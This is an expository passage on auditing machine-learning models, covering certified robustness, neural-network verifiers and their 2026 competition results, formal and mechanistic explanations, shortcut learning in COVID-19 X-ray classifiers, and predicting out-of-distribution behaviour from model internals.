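Programs called verifiers can sometimes prove that no small change to an input alters a model's decision, which spares an auditor from searching for robustness faults and wondering how many she missed. One kind of explanation, the closest counterfactual, gives the same information.

Let F be the lender's model and x one application. The model is locally robust at x up to a distance ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x. The robustness radius at x is the distance up to which this holds. Certified robustness means that someone has proved a lower bound on the radius. This bound may be much smaller than the radius.

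No useful credit model is robust for every applicant. If it accepts some people and refuses others, its decision is fragile for anyone close enough to the boundary between them. An auditor can therefore ask about robustness over a distribution, which is the share of applicants in that distribution for whom the model is robust up to ε. She might draw 299 applicants at random and run a verifier on each. If the model passes every time, she has proof that it is robust for those 299, but her conclusion about everyone else is only statistical, as with any random test.

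*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter alternative, global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same decision unless the model abstains on at least one of them. The abstentions form a strip along the decision boundary, and the lender could send applicants in that strip to a loan officer.

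### The distance to the closest counterfactual

The distance to the closest counterfactual is the robustness radius by definition. In the earlier example, where the model accepts an applicant when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive, the distance from (3, 2) to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

12 / √(3² + 4²) = 12/5 = 2.4.

This is a straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest change to any one input, lowering both inputs by 12/7, or about 1.71, is enough to change the decision. If it means the sum of the changes, the smallest change that works is lowering b by 3. A certificate therefore has to specify its distance measure and, for a credit model, how many pounds of income count as much as one past default.

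Suppose the lender's software returns the counterfactual (3, −1.5), which is 3.5 away. The auditor can confirm with one query that the model refuses this applicant, which proves that the radius is at most 3.5. She still doesn't know whether a closer counterfactual exists, although in this example one does. To certify a radius, someone has to prove that every input within it gets the original decision. The formula above is enough to prove this for a linear model, but a neural network requires a verifier.

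Günther and colleagues' theorem that counterfactuals are uninformative on differentiable functions (their Proposition 18) doesn't contradict this, because it is about "weak" counterfactuals, meaning any input with a different decision, however far away. A weak counterfactual may be the closest one, but the auditor can't tell by looking at it.

Günther and colleagues add that the negative result holds for the closest counterfactual that changes only one feature. Lenders have reason to prefer these because "£3,000 more income" is easy to follow. In the example, the closest such counterfactual lowers b by 3, a distance that overstates the radius of 2.4 by a quarter. For a linear model with 20 equally weighted inputs, the single-feature distance is about 4.5 times the radius.

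### Attacks and verifiers

An attack searches for a counterfactual within ε, usually by following the model's gradient. If it finds one, the radius is at most ε. Otherwise, the auditor learns nothing certain about the radius.

An incomplete verifier calculates bounds on the model's output over a region of inputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works with ranges instead of single numbers. If a and b can each move by up to 1 from (3, 2), then 3a lies between 6 and 12 and 4b between 4 and 12, so the score, 3a + 4b − 5, lies between 5 and 19. The score stays positive, which certifies the decision for the whole region.

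In a network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer, and the bounds get looser because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a network copies an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, into two units u and v, and outputs u − v + 0.6. The output is always 0.6, but the interval method allows u = 0 and v = 1 together, so it can only bound the output between −0.4 and 1.6. An incomplete verifier then returns "unknown", although the decision never changes.

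A complete verifier would settle every case if it had unlimited time. The usual method, branch and bound, splits the region and recomputes the bounds on each piece. Splitting the range of x from 0 to 1 at 0.5 gives output bounds of 0.1 and 1.1 on both halves. Both lower bounds are positive, so the decision holds over the whole region. The verifier keeps splitting until its bounds prove the decision on every piece or it finds a counterfactual. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the verifier often runs out of time.

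| Method, run at distance ε | Possible proof | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The radius is at most ε | No conclusion |
| Incomplete verifier | The radius is at least ε | No conclusion |
| Complete verifier | Either of these | No conclusion, but only if time runs out |

An auditor can measure the radius by running a complete verifier at different distances. If she knows the radius lies between 0 and 4, ten runs that each halve the range will locate it to within 0.004.

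Randomised smoothing works for models that are too large for these methods. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the most common decision. Suppose at least a share p of noisy copies get that decision and at most a share q get the runner-up. Cullen and colleagues give the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Since p and q come from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

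The method needs only queries, which makes it attractive to an outside auditor, but it certifies the vote rather than the original model. If the lender's live system scores each application once, without noise, the certificate does not cover that system.

### How far verifiers reach

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit that averaged about 140 seconds. Many of the properties were local robustness, but others included the safety of controllers. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

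The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. An auditor can't assume the same rate on a lender's network, because researchers proposed the problems and the participating teams voted on which to include. Some problems were deliberately hard, and one set of 60 included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds before the competition.

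A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple combined an attack with an incomplete verifier and ran without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. So simple tools find most of the known faults, and the main advantage of sophisticated tools is in ruling faults out.

Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one new tool, 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. The new tool's developer blames a late error in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch, and when tools disagreed, the organisers relied on another tool to produce a valid counterexample. They don't yet require proofs that a separate program could check, though they call this a longer-term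 goal.

The auditor also needs to know what a tool means by "holds". An entry called SobolBox reported that 204 properties held because its search had found no violation, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so an auditor might reasonably want a checkable proof from it before she relies on it.

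Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a computer running the network rounds at every step. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, according to Ladner and colleagues. They tightened the rule in 2026 but say that different software can still give different results for cases extremely close to the boundary. An auditor should therefore not rely on a proof that leaves almost no margin.

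### Which features settle the decision

Researchers in formal explainability use logic to define which features are enough to settle a decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A formal explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature. It resembles an anchor, but allows no exceptions.

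In the example, if a is held at 3, the score is 4 + 4b, which is negative when b is below −1. If b is held at 2, the score is 3a + 3, which is negative when a is below −1. Neither feature is sufficient on its own, so the explanation is "both", which tells the auditor very little.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, restrict the definition to inputs within a distance ε of the applicant. The explanation then depends on ε:

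| Straight-line distance ε | Formal explanations at (3, 2) |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | The empty set |
| From 2.4 to just under 3 | {a}, or alternatively {b} |
| From 3 to just under 4 | {b} |
| 4 or more | {a, b} |

The decision flips if b alone falls by 3 or if a alone falls by 4. A change of between 3 and 4 does not flip the decision as long as b stays the same.

The top row is an instance of a general rule that the empty set is sufficient exactly when the model is locally robust, so the best result for an auditor checking robustness is an explanation that names no features. If the set is empty, every feature is free to move, and "sufficient" means that every input within ε gets the same decision, which is the definition of local robustness.

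The link is just as direct when distance is the number of features changed. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a group of k features can change the decision if and only if some counterfactual changes k features. The size of the smallest such group is the distance to the closest counterfactual.

Huang and Marques-Silva find an explanation by starting with every feature fixed and freeing one at a time. Each time, they use a complete verifier to check whether a counterfactual now exists within ε. If one does, or if the verifier runs out of time, they fix that feature again. Timeouts can therefore make the final set larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient. Another version starts by freeing every feature at once. If the verifier proves that there is no counterfactual, it stops and returns the empty set.

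That opening step is an ordinary robustness check, so a formal explanation can certify robustness only because a verifier has already done so. The explanation adds information when the model is not robust. If ε is 3.5, for example, the explanation shows that the decision can't change unless b does, so the lender should check b most carefully.

These explanations take more computation than the robustness check alone. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes computing them as about as hard as deciding robustness, allowing for the number of features. In the 2026 competition, each problem on one set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs had a time limit of about 100 seconds. Freeing the inputs one by one would take 3,072 runs, or up to 85 hours for a single explanation.

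The networks in published tests were much smaller. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, the unrestricted method of Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva (2019) could handle networks with about 20 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative values and pass other values on unchanged. With the distance limit, Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each explanation took five verifier runs, with a limit of 80 minutes per run on a two-core computer, and larger distances took longer. *VeriX* (2022) also aims to produce verified explanations of deep networks, and *Logic-Based Explainability* reports that a series of recent methods has made such explanations considerably more scalable.

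### What a clear gradient map shows

Verifiers need a lot of computation, so an auditor would find it convenient to judge robustness from a gradient map instead. There is some evidence that robust models have more readable maps. Günther and colleagues cite several studies of image classifiers in which ordinary models' maps were often noisy, while people could frequently make sense of robust models' maps. This fits their theorems, under which gradients are informative when a function has limited slope and curvature.

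However, these studies go from robustness to clear maps, while the auditor has to infer robustness from a clear map. This inference can fail, as in the linear example, where the gradient is (3, 4) at every input. The applicants at (3, 2) and (1, 0.6) therefore get the same perfectly clean map, but the radius is 2.4 for the first and only 0.08 for the second, whose score is 0.4.

The auditor could try to correct for this by dividing the score by the gradient's length, but that works only if the gradient stays about the same all the way to the boundary. For the earlier income model with a spike next to the applicant, it would give a distance of £10,000 instead of the true £430.

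A robust model can also have a noisy gradient map. The smooth income model gives a score of 0.02(x − 20) for an income of x thousand pounds. Adding a rapid ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) makes the gradient swing between −0.98 and 1.02, so its sign can change from one applicant to the next. But the ripple moves the score by at most 0.001, so the radius for an applicant on £30,000 is still at least £9,950.

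These functions are artificial, and in trained image models the correlation may be strong enough to help a developer decide which models to verify first. But an auditor can't get a robustness radius from a clear map, and a provider who knew that she trusted clear maps would have a reason to train models to produce them.

### Guarantees about circuits

Mechanistic explanations can also come with guarantees, some about the model and others only about the explanation. Many of these explanations are circuits, parts of the network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at constant values and checking, on a sample of inputs, that the output stays about the same.

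Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the match over a whole region of inputs. Their definition requires that for every input z in the region,

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. To check this, they join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and ask α,β-CROWN whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. A second definition lets the rest of the network take any values that it could take for inputs in the region, because the choice of constants can be arbitrary. In their experiments on image networks, even infinitesimal changes to the input broke the match for circuits found by sampling.

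Such a proof can support a claim about robustness. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the circuit's score never falls below 0.15 in the region. The model's score then stays at or above 0.05 there, so its decision doesn't change. But the verifier had to analyse the full model to prove the match, and the auditor could have used it to check the decision directly. The circuit saves work only if she wants to check several properties over the same region.

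A circuit proven faithful to a network may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One of its six units computes x₂, and that unit alone matches the network on every input. A second circuit uses two other units, one that computes x₁ and one that computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ. Together they also give x₂ on every input, though neither can do so alone. Both circuits are exactly faithful but describe different computations, so an auditor who receives a proven circuit can't assume it is the whole mechanism.

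*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies which components belong to a circuit. Researchers find a circuit using example inputs, such as photos of crocodiles, and a slightly different set of photos may produce a different circuit. The method repeats the search many times, deleting each example with probability p in each run. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs, and as out if the search omits it in more than a share τ. Otherwise it abstains.

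Their theorem states that, with high confidence, the certified components stay in or out for any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 5.67, so the result holds under any five edits. With p = 0.5 and the same τ, r is 0. The method must therefore discard most of the examples in each run to guarantee much.

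This guarantee concerns the stability of the search for an explanation. A search that ignored the examples and always returned the same three neurons would be perfectly stable, so it would be certified even though it explained nothing. Anani and colleagues report that their circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and had up to 80% fewer components, but the theorem does not guarantee these measured improvements.

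A stable explanation can even omit the faults an auditor is looking for. In the crocodile example, the certified circuit keeps a component that responds to teeth and leaves out an unstable one that responds to birds. The model still contains the bird component, which an auditor checking for spurious cues would want to know about.

### From certified to secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that even correct certificates of robustness may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main reason is that the radius measures the distance to the nearest change of decision, whether or not the decision is right, so a model that refuses everyone has an infinite radius.

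A manipulated input can therefore have a certificate too. Suppose an applicant's true details are (1, 0). The example model gives them a score of −2 and rejects the application with a certified radius of 0.4. If the applicant falsifies the form to read (3, 2), the model accepts it with a certified radius of 2.4. A lender who took the larger radius as a sign that the form was genuine would be wrong, because here the false details have the larger radius.

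This is a serious problem for a lender that uses certificates to screen live applications, but less so for an auditor. She can choose test cases she knows to be genuine, with known correct decisions, and count how many the model decides correctly with a proof that no change within ε would alter the decision. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker can't move the input further than the certified distance. Their claim that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate therefore seems too strong for audits.

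Their point about distance measures applies fully to audits. Suppose an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and a certified straight-line radius of 0.5. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate applies only up to a change of 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is just over two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Rotating the image may take it outside the certified region, even if a person would hardly notice the change. These certificates also don't cover backdoors or theft of the model.

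Certificates can also help attackers by showing where a search would fail. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An auditor could follow this advice by publishing the share of cases that passed and keeping the individual radii private.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They present this as likely and call for research into how people understand such claims. In the meantime, an auditor can reduce the risk by reporting exactly what she proved: the version of the model, the cases she sampled and how, the distance measure, the value of ε, and the verifier that produced the proofs.

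## Generalisation: predicting behaviour on new data from a model's internals

A robustness certificate covers inputs near a case the auditor has chosen. She also wants to know how often the model will be right about next year's applicants, whose data may not be near any of those cases.

### Two claims about new data

If the lender claims that the model's accuracy will hold on new cases from the same distribution as its test data, an auditor can check this without an explanation. Suppose she draws 1,000 past applicants at random from those the lender kept out of training, and the model is right about 900 of them. She can then estimate its accuracy at 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants, the margin is about 0.6 points. An explanation adds little to this, although researchers have used a few mechanistic explanations to prove bounds on accuracy.

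The claim that the model will do well under distribution shift is a different one. Some shifts are easy to account for. If the model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and 90% of applicants are salaried, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, it will be 77.5%, and no mix of the two groups can bring it below 60%. Both predictions assume that accuracy within each group stays the same. The auditor also has to know which groups matter, and an explanation might suggest them.

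Other shifts bring cases of a kind the old data never included. Suppose the past applicants with low savings were exactly those who rented their homes. The rules "refuse people with low savings" and "refuse renters" then give the same decision for every past applicant, so an auditor cannot tell which rule the model follows by testing it on them. The rules give different decisions once homeowners with low savings start to apply. With a correct explanation of the model, the auditor could predict its decisions on these homeowners. To predict its accuracy, she would also need to know whether they will repay their loans, which she cannot learn from the explanation.

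### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. In a well-known case from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what the models had learnt.

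The training data made it easy for the models to learn shortcuts. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources also separated positive images from negative ones. The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling probably wasn't the cause.

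The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows drawn on the images, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. A second method trained a network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs, the markers and the image borders. This network learns how the two collections differ, which is not necessarily what the classifiers use, so the researchers also ran the altered images through the classifiers. The classifiers reliably gave them the opposite diagnosis.

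DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the markers affected the model's predictions by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The swap test was necessary because a heat map can highlight a tag that the model ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found with planted tags.

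The test on Spanish images had already revealed a problem before the researchers reported any heat map. The explanations suggested the cause, and the swaps established it. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on outside data is not enough, because some shortcuts work in several hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a clue and seem accurate in each. The researchers conclude that hospitals should require explanations before they use such models.

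A heat map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model that works out a patient's sex from the chest might well produce a map centred on the chest too. Later studies have continued to rely on such maps. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites the warning about outside data and responds with heat maps of example scans, which mostly show the model reacting to signs of disease. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that its maps highlighted diseased areas as well as tubes, wires and annotations, but says only that these other features are "possibly" shortcuts.

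### Hundreds of models that fit the same data

DeGrave and colleagues had outside data. An auditor without such data would want to predict the model's behaviour on new data from its internals. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether this is possible on a task where they knew which rules a model could learn.

In one study, researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules. One requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

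| Example | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | Yes | Familiar data |
| `((()` | No | No | Familiar data |
| `())(` | Yes | No | New data only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On 1,000 new strings like the one in the last row, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many fell in between.

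Another 18 models accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the bad ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models suppress it on familiar data but not on new data. If so, an auditor could test such a model on every familiar string without detecting the rule.

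The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that give each position in the input a weight determining how much it contributes to the next step of the computation. A position in a string is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its weights separate violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

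Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. The absence of such a head is less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings didn't have one.

The researchers also tested how well different kinds of information could predict whether a model belonged to the group that follows the nesting rule. The score in this table is the chance that a predictor ranks a random model from that group above a random model from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5:

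| Predictor | Other models with the same settings available | No models with the same settings available |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An auditor who has seen other models with the same number of layers and training settings can predict the rule better from those settings than from the internals. The internals help when the settings are new to her, but a score of 0.73 still means that more than a quarter of such pairs are in the wrong order.

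Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result in 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. An attention head that concentrates on the main auxiliary was present in 59 models, and about 76% of these followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences. But the published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models (67%) followed it, so finding the head raises the probability by only nine percentage points.

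### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule because the model uses them to apply it. They made every head give equal weight to all the positions it could see, which erases the hierarchical pattern but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The effect of erasing the pattern depended on the type of head. Some heads always favour violations, and models with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect. A more common type favours violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions. Models with this type became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so these heads were interfering with the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it.

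This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. An auditor would have to classify them on familiar strings, and erasing the pattern in heads classified that way tended to make both types of model worse. A quarter of the second type switched to consistently favouring violations on new strings. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated. In the question-forming models, removing the heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, without claiming that they are common.

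Even so, one such case shows that an explanation can be wrong about how a model works and still predict what it will do. The argument for verification by explanation starts from the premise that explanations are faithful, but an auditor does not need faithfulness to predict behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation alone.

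Li and colleagues could measure the correlation because they had hundreds of models and knew how each one behaved on the new strings. An auditor usually has one model. She could ask the lender to train many similar ones, but she would need new cases to test them on, and she could run those cases through the original model instead. Predicting from internals is most useful when she can't obtain or invent new cases, but then she also can't check that the correlation holds.

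An unfaithful explanation is also a poor basis for a certificate. If a model doesn't use an internal pattern to apply a rule, finding that pattern can't prove that the model follows the rule.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that parts of a model that do contribute to its answers can be better predictors than parts chosen without regard to what they do. They tried to predict whether each answer from a language model, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, was correct. They used five tasks:

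- IOI: work out which of two people a sentence refers to;
- PriceTag: decide whether a price lies between two bounds;
- RAVEL: recall facts;
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects;
- UnlearnHP: follow instructions, in a test from research on making models "unlearn" material.

The paper's main method, counterfactual simulation, requires a description of the steps by which the model solves the task. In the PriceTag task, the model checks whether the price is below the upper bound and whether it is above the lower bound, and answers yes if both are true. Suppose the question is whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10. To check the first step, the method copies the internal values that represent "below the upper bound" into the model while it processes another question, such as whether a $12 item costs between $5 and $10. The model would normally answer no, but with the copied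 values it should answer yes, because $12 is above the lower bound. If copying the values into many other questions has the expected effect, the method predicts that the original answer is correct.

The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the value of such a step from the model's internals. If the classifier has low confidence about whether the model has represented "below" or "above", the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

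Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. They also compared them with probes, which are classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using internal values, in this case values chosen without regard to their role in the task. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are some of the scores under shift, where 0.5 is again guessing:

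| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Best ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, other language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, other language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, other worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
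| MMLU, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Value probing was usually worse, scoring only 0.611 on IOI in another language. Testing on familiar data can mislead. On PriceTag, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

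This method could help a provider flag doubtful answers from a deployed model, since it doesn't require the right answer to a new question. But on PriceTag in the new format, it would rank a wrong answer above a right one about 14% of the time. It requires access to the model's internals, a set of questions the model is known to answer correctly, and a good description of how the model solves the task. The advantage was smaller on MMLU, where researchers know little about the model's methods beyond the multiple-choice format. All ten shifts kept the underlying task the same, whereas a recession could change which applicants repay.

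Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. This seems to conflict with the bracket-model results, but Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models followed, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model. Huang and colleagues also found that some internal values in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. A feature that affects the answer therefore isn't necessarily a good predictor, so an auditor has to test whether an explanation predicts behaviour separately from whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

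### Explanations that match only on familiar data

Researchers often explain a network by simplifying it and describing the simpler version. They justify this by showing that the two versions behave alike, usually on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two versions still behave alike on new data.

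They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models made no errors on familiar arrangements of brackets and almost none on new arrangements, but were correct about 75% of the time on deeper nesting. They then simplified the vectors that determine which positions the second layer's attention head attends to, keeping only the few directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

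With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still got nearly everything right. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't happen.

Another simplification restricted the head's attention to the position with the highest weight. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so this time the auditor would have been too optimistic about the original. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code when they tested these models on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps were larger when a prediction depended on using one feature precisely than when several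 nearby clues were enough.

The same thing could happen with the lender's model. Suppose interest rates barely moved in the years its data cover. A simplified version of the model that ignores interest rates would reproduce nearly all past decisions, and the lender could truthfully report that this explanation is 99% faithful. If rates then rose sharply, the explanation could stop matching the model's decisions, even if the model still performed well, because its faithfulness was measured only on data from when rates were steady.

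A simplified version of a model can also perform differently from the model on familiar data. Anani and colleagues, whose method certifies which components belong to a circuit, report that the full network's accuracy on familiar photos was 0.78, while a certified circuit with about a third of the network's components reached 0.95. The circuit may be useful, but an auditor can't use its accuracy as a measure of the full network's.

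Other kinds of explanation have similar problems. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that neurons in the language model BERT could seem to represent simple concepts partly because researchers had inspected them on narrow datasets. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites this work, along with evidence that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar data.

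Some explanations still hold when the input changes greatly, such as from text to images. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used only text to find readable features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of these features also responded to relevant images. One responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But this doesn't show that the model will answer questions about text and images of the bridge equally well, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous ways to test whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

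### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations could themselves serve as a kind of test. Two models can have the same benchmark scores even when one uses a sound method and the other a fragile shortcut, and examining their internals could tell them apart before the shortcut fails. Lee, Liu and colleagues would count this as evaluation if a test could prove the resulting claims wrong, other researchers could reproduce them, and they predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

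Their main example shows why the last standard matters. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might represent "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the model is biased because it infers gender from a person's job, but if it represents "man", there may be nothing wrong. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the training data, and repeating the test on similar data won't help. The explanations differ only in what they predict for a woman who is a doctor or a man who isn't. As with the lender's rules about renters and savings, the auditor can resolve the ambiguity only by testing new cases.

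Biderman and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which researchers find data where the supposed mechanism would still work but the likely shortcuts would fail, and check whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour there. An auditor could ask the lender to write down such predictions before anyone runs the test. If the lender claims that its model bases decisions on savings and not on whether applicants rent, it should be willing to predict the decisions for homeowners with low savings. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation even if the model's decisions were good.

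Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods and find that none yet meets all three requirements. They rate probes as reproducible, but only "maybe" testable and predictive. They say that attention patterns meet none of the requirements, which seems too harsh because Li and colleagues predicted behaviour from attention patterns, at least in toy models.

If the methods improve, this approach will support prediction much more than certification. Suppose a method has correctly predicted whether a model would cope with each of 20 past shifts. If the next shift is a random draw from the same population of shifts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the method is right at least 86% of the time. But past shifts may not represent future ones, just as past cases may not. A recession or a new kind of fraud, for example, may not resemble the previous 20 shifts.

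*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that language models tend to generalise between two ways of writing an arithmetic problem when both engage the same internal units. The paper acknowledges that it can't explain why this happens, when it should fail, or what the shared units compute. It describes its result as statistical prediction, "admittedly far" from formal guarantees of correctness. Such a guarantee would require connecting the units to the procedure they carry out. An auditor would also have to specify which inputs the guarantee covers, and nobody can do that for a shift they haven't foreseen.

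## Proofs of accuracy built from mechanistic explanations

Researchers have used mechanistic explanations to prove accuracy for a few very small networks, on tasks so simple that anyone can describe every possible input. In the clearest example, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network performs its task, then used this knowledge to prove that it gives the right answer for at least a certain share of all possible inputs. By contrast, most robustness proofs cover only the region around a single input.

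### A network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They trained each one from a different random seed, on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right about 99.92% of all inputs.

The researchers then studied the weights to find out how the networks do this. The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers and favours larger ones, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. In the example, 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets about 23%, and 12 and 20 get practically none. The head then copies the numbers to the output, raising the network's score for each number as the answer in proportion to its share of the attention. The network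 outputs the number with the highest score, which is 50.

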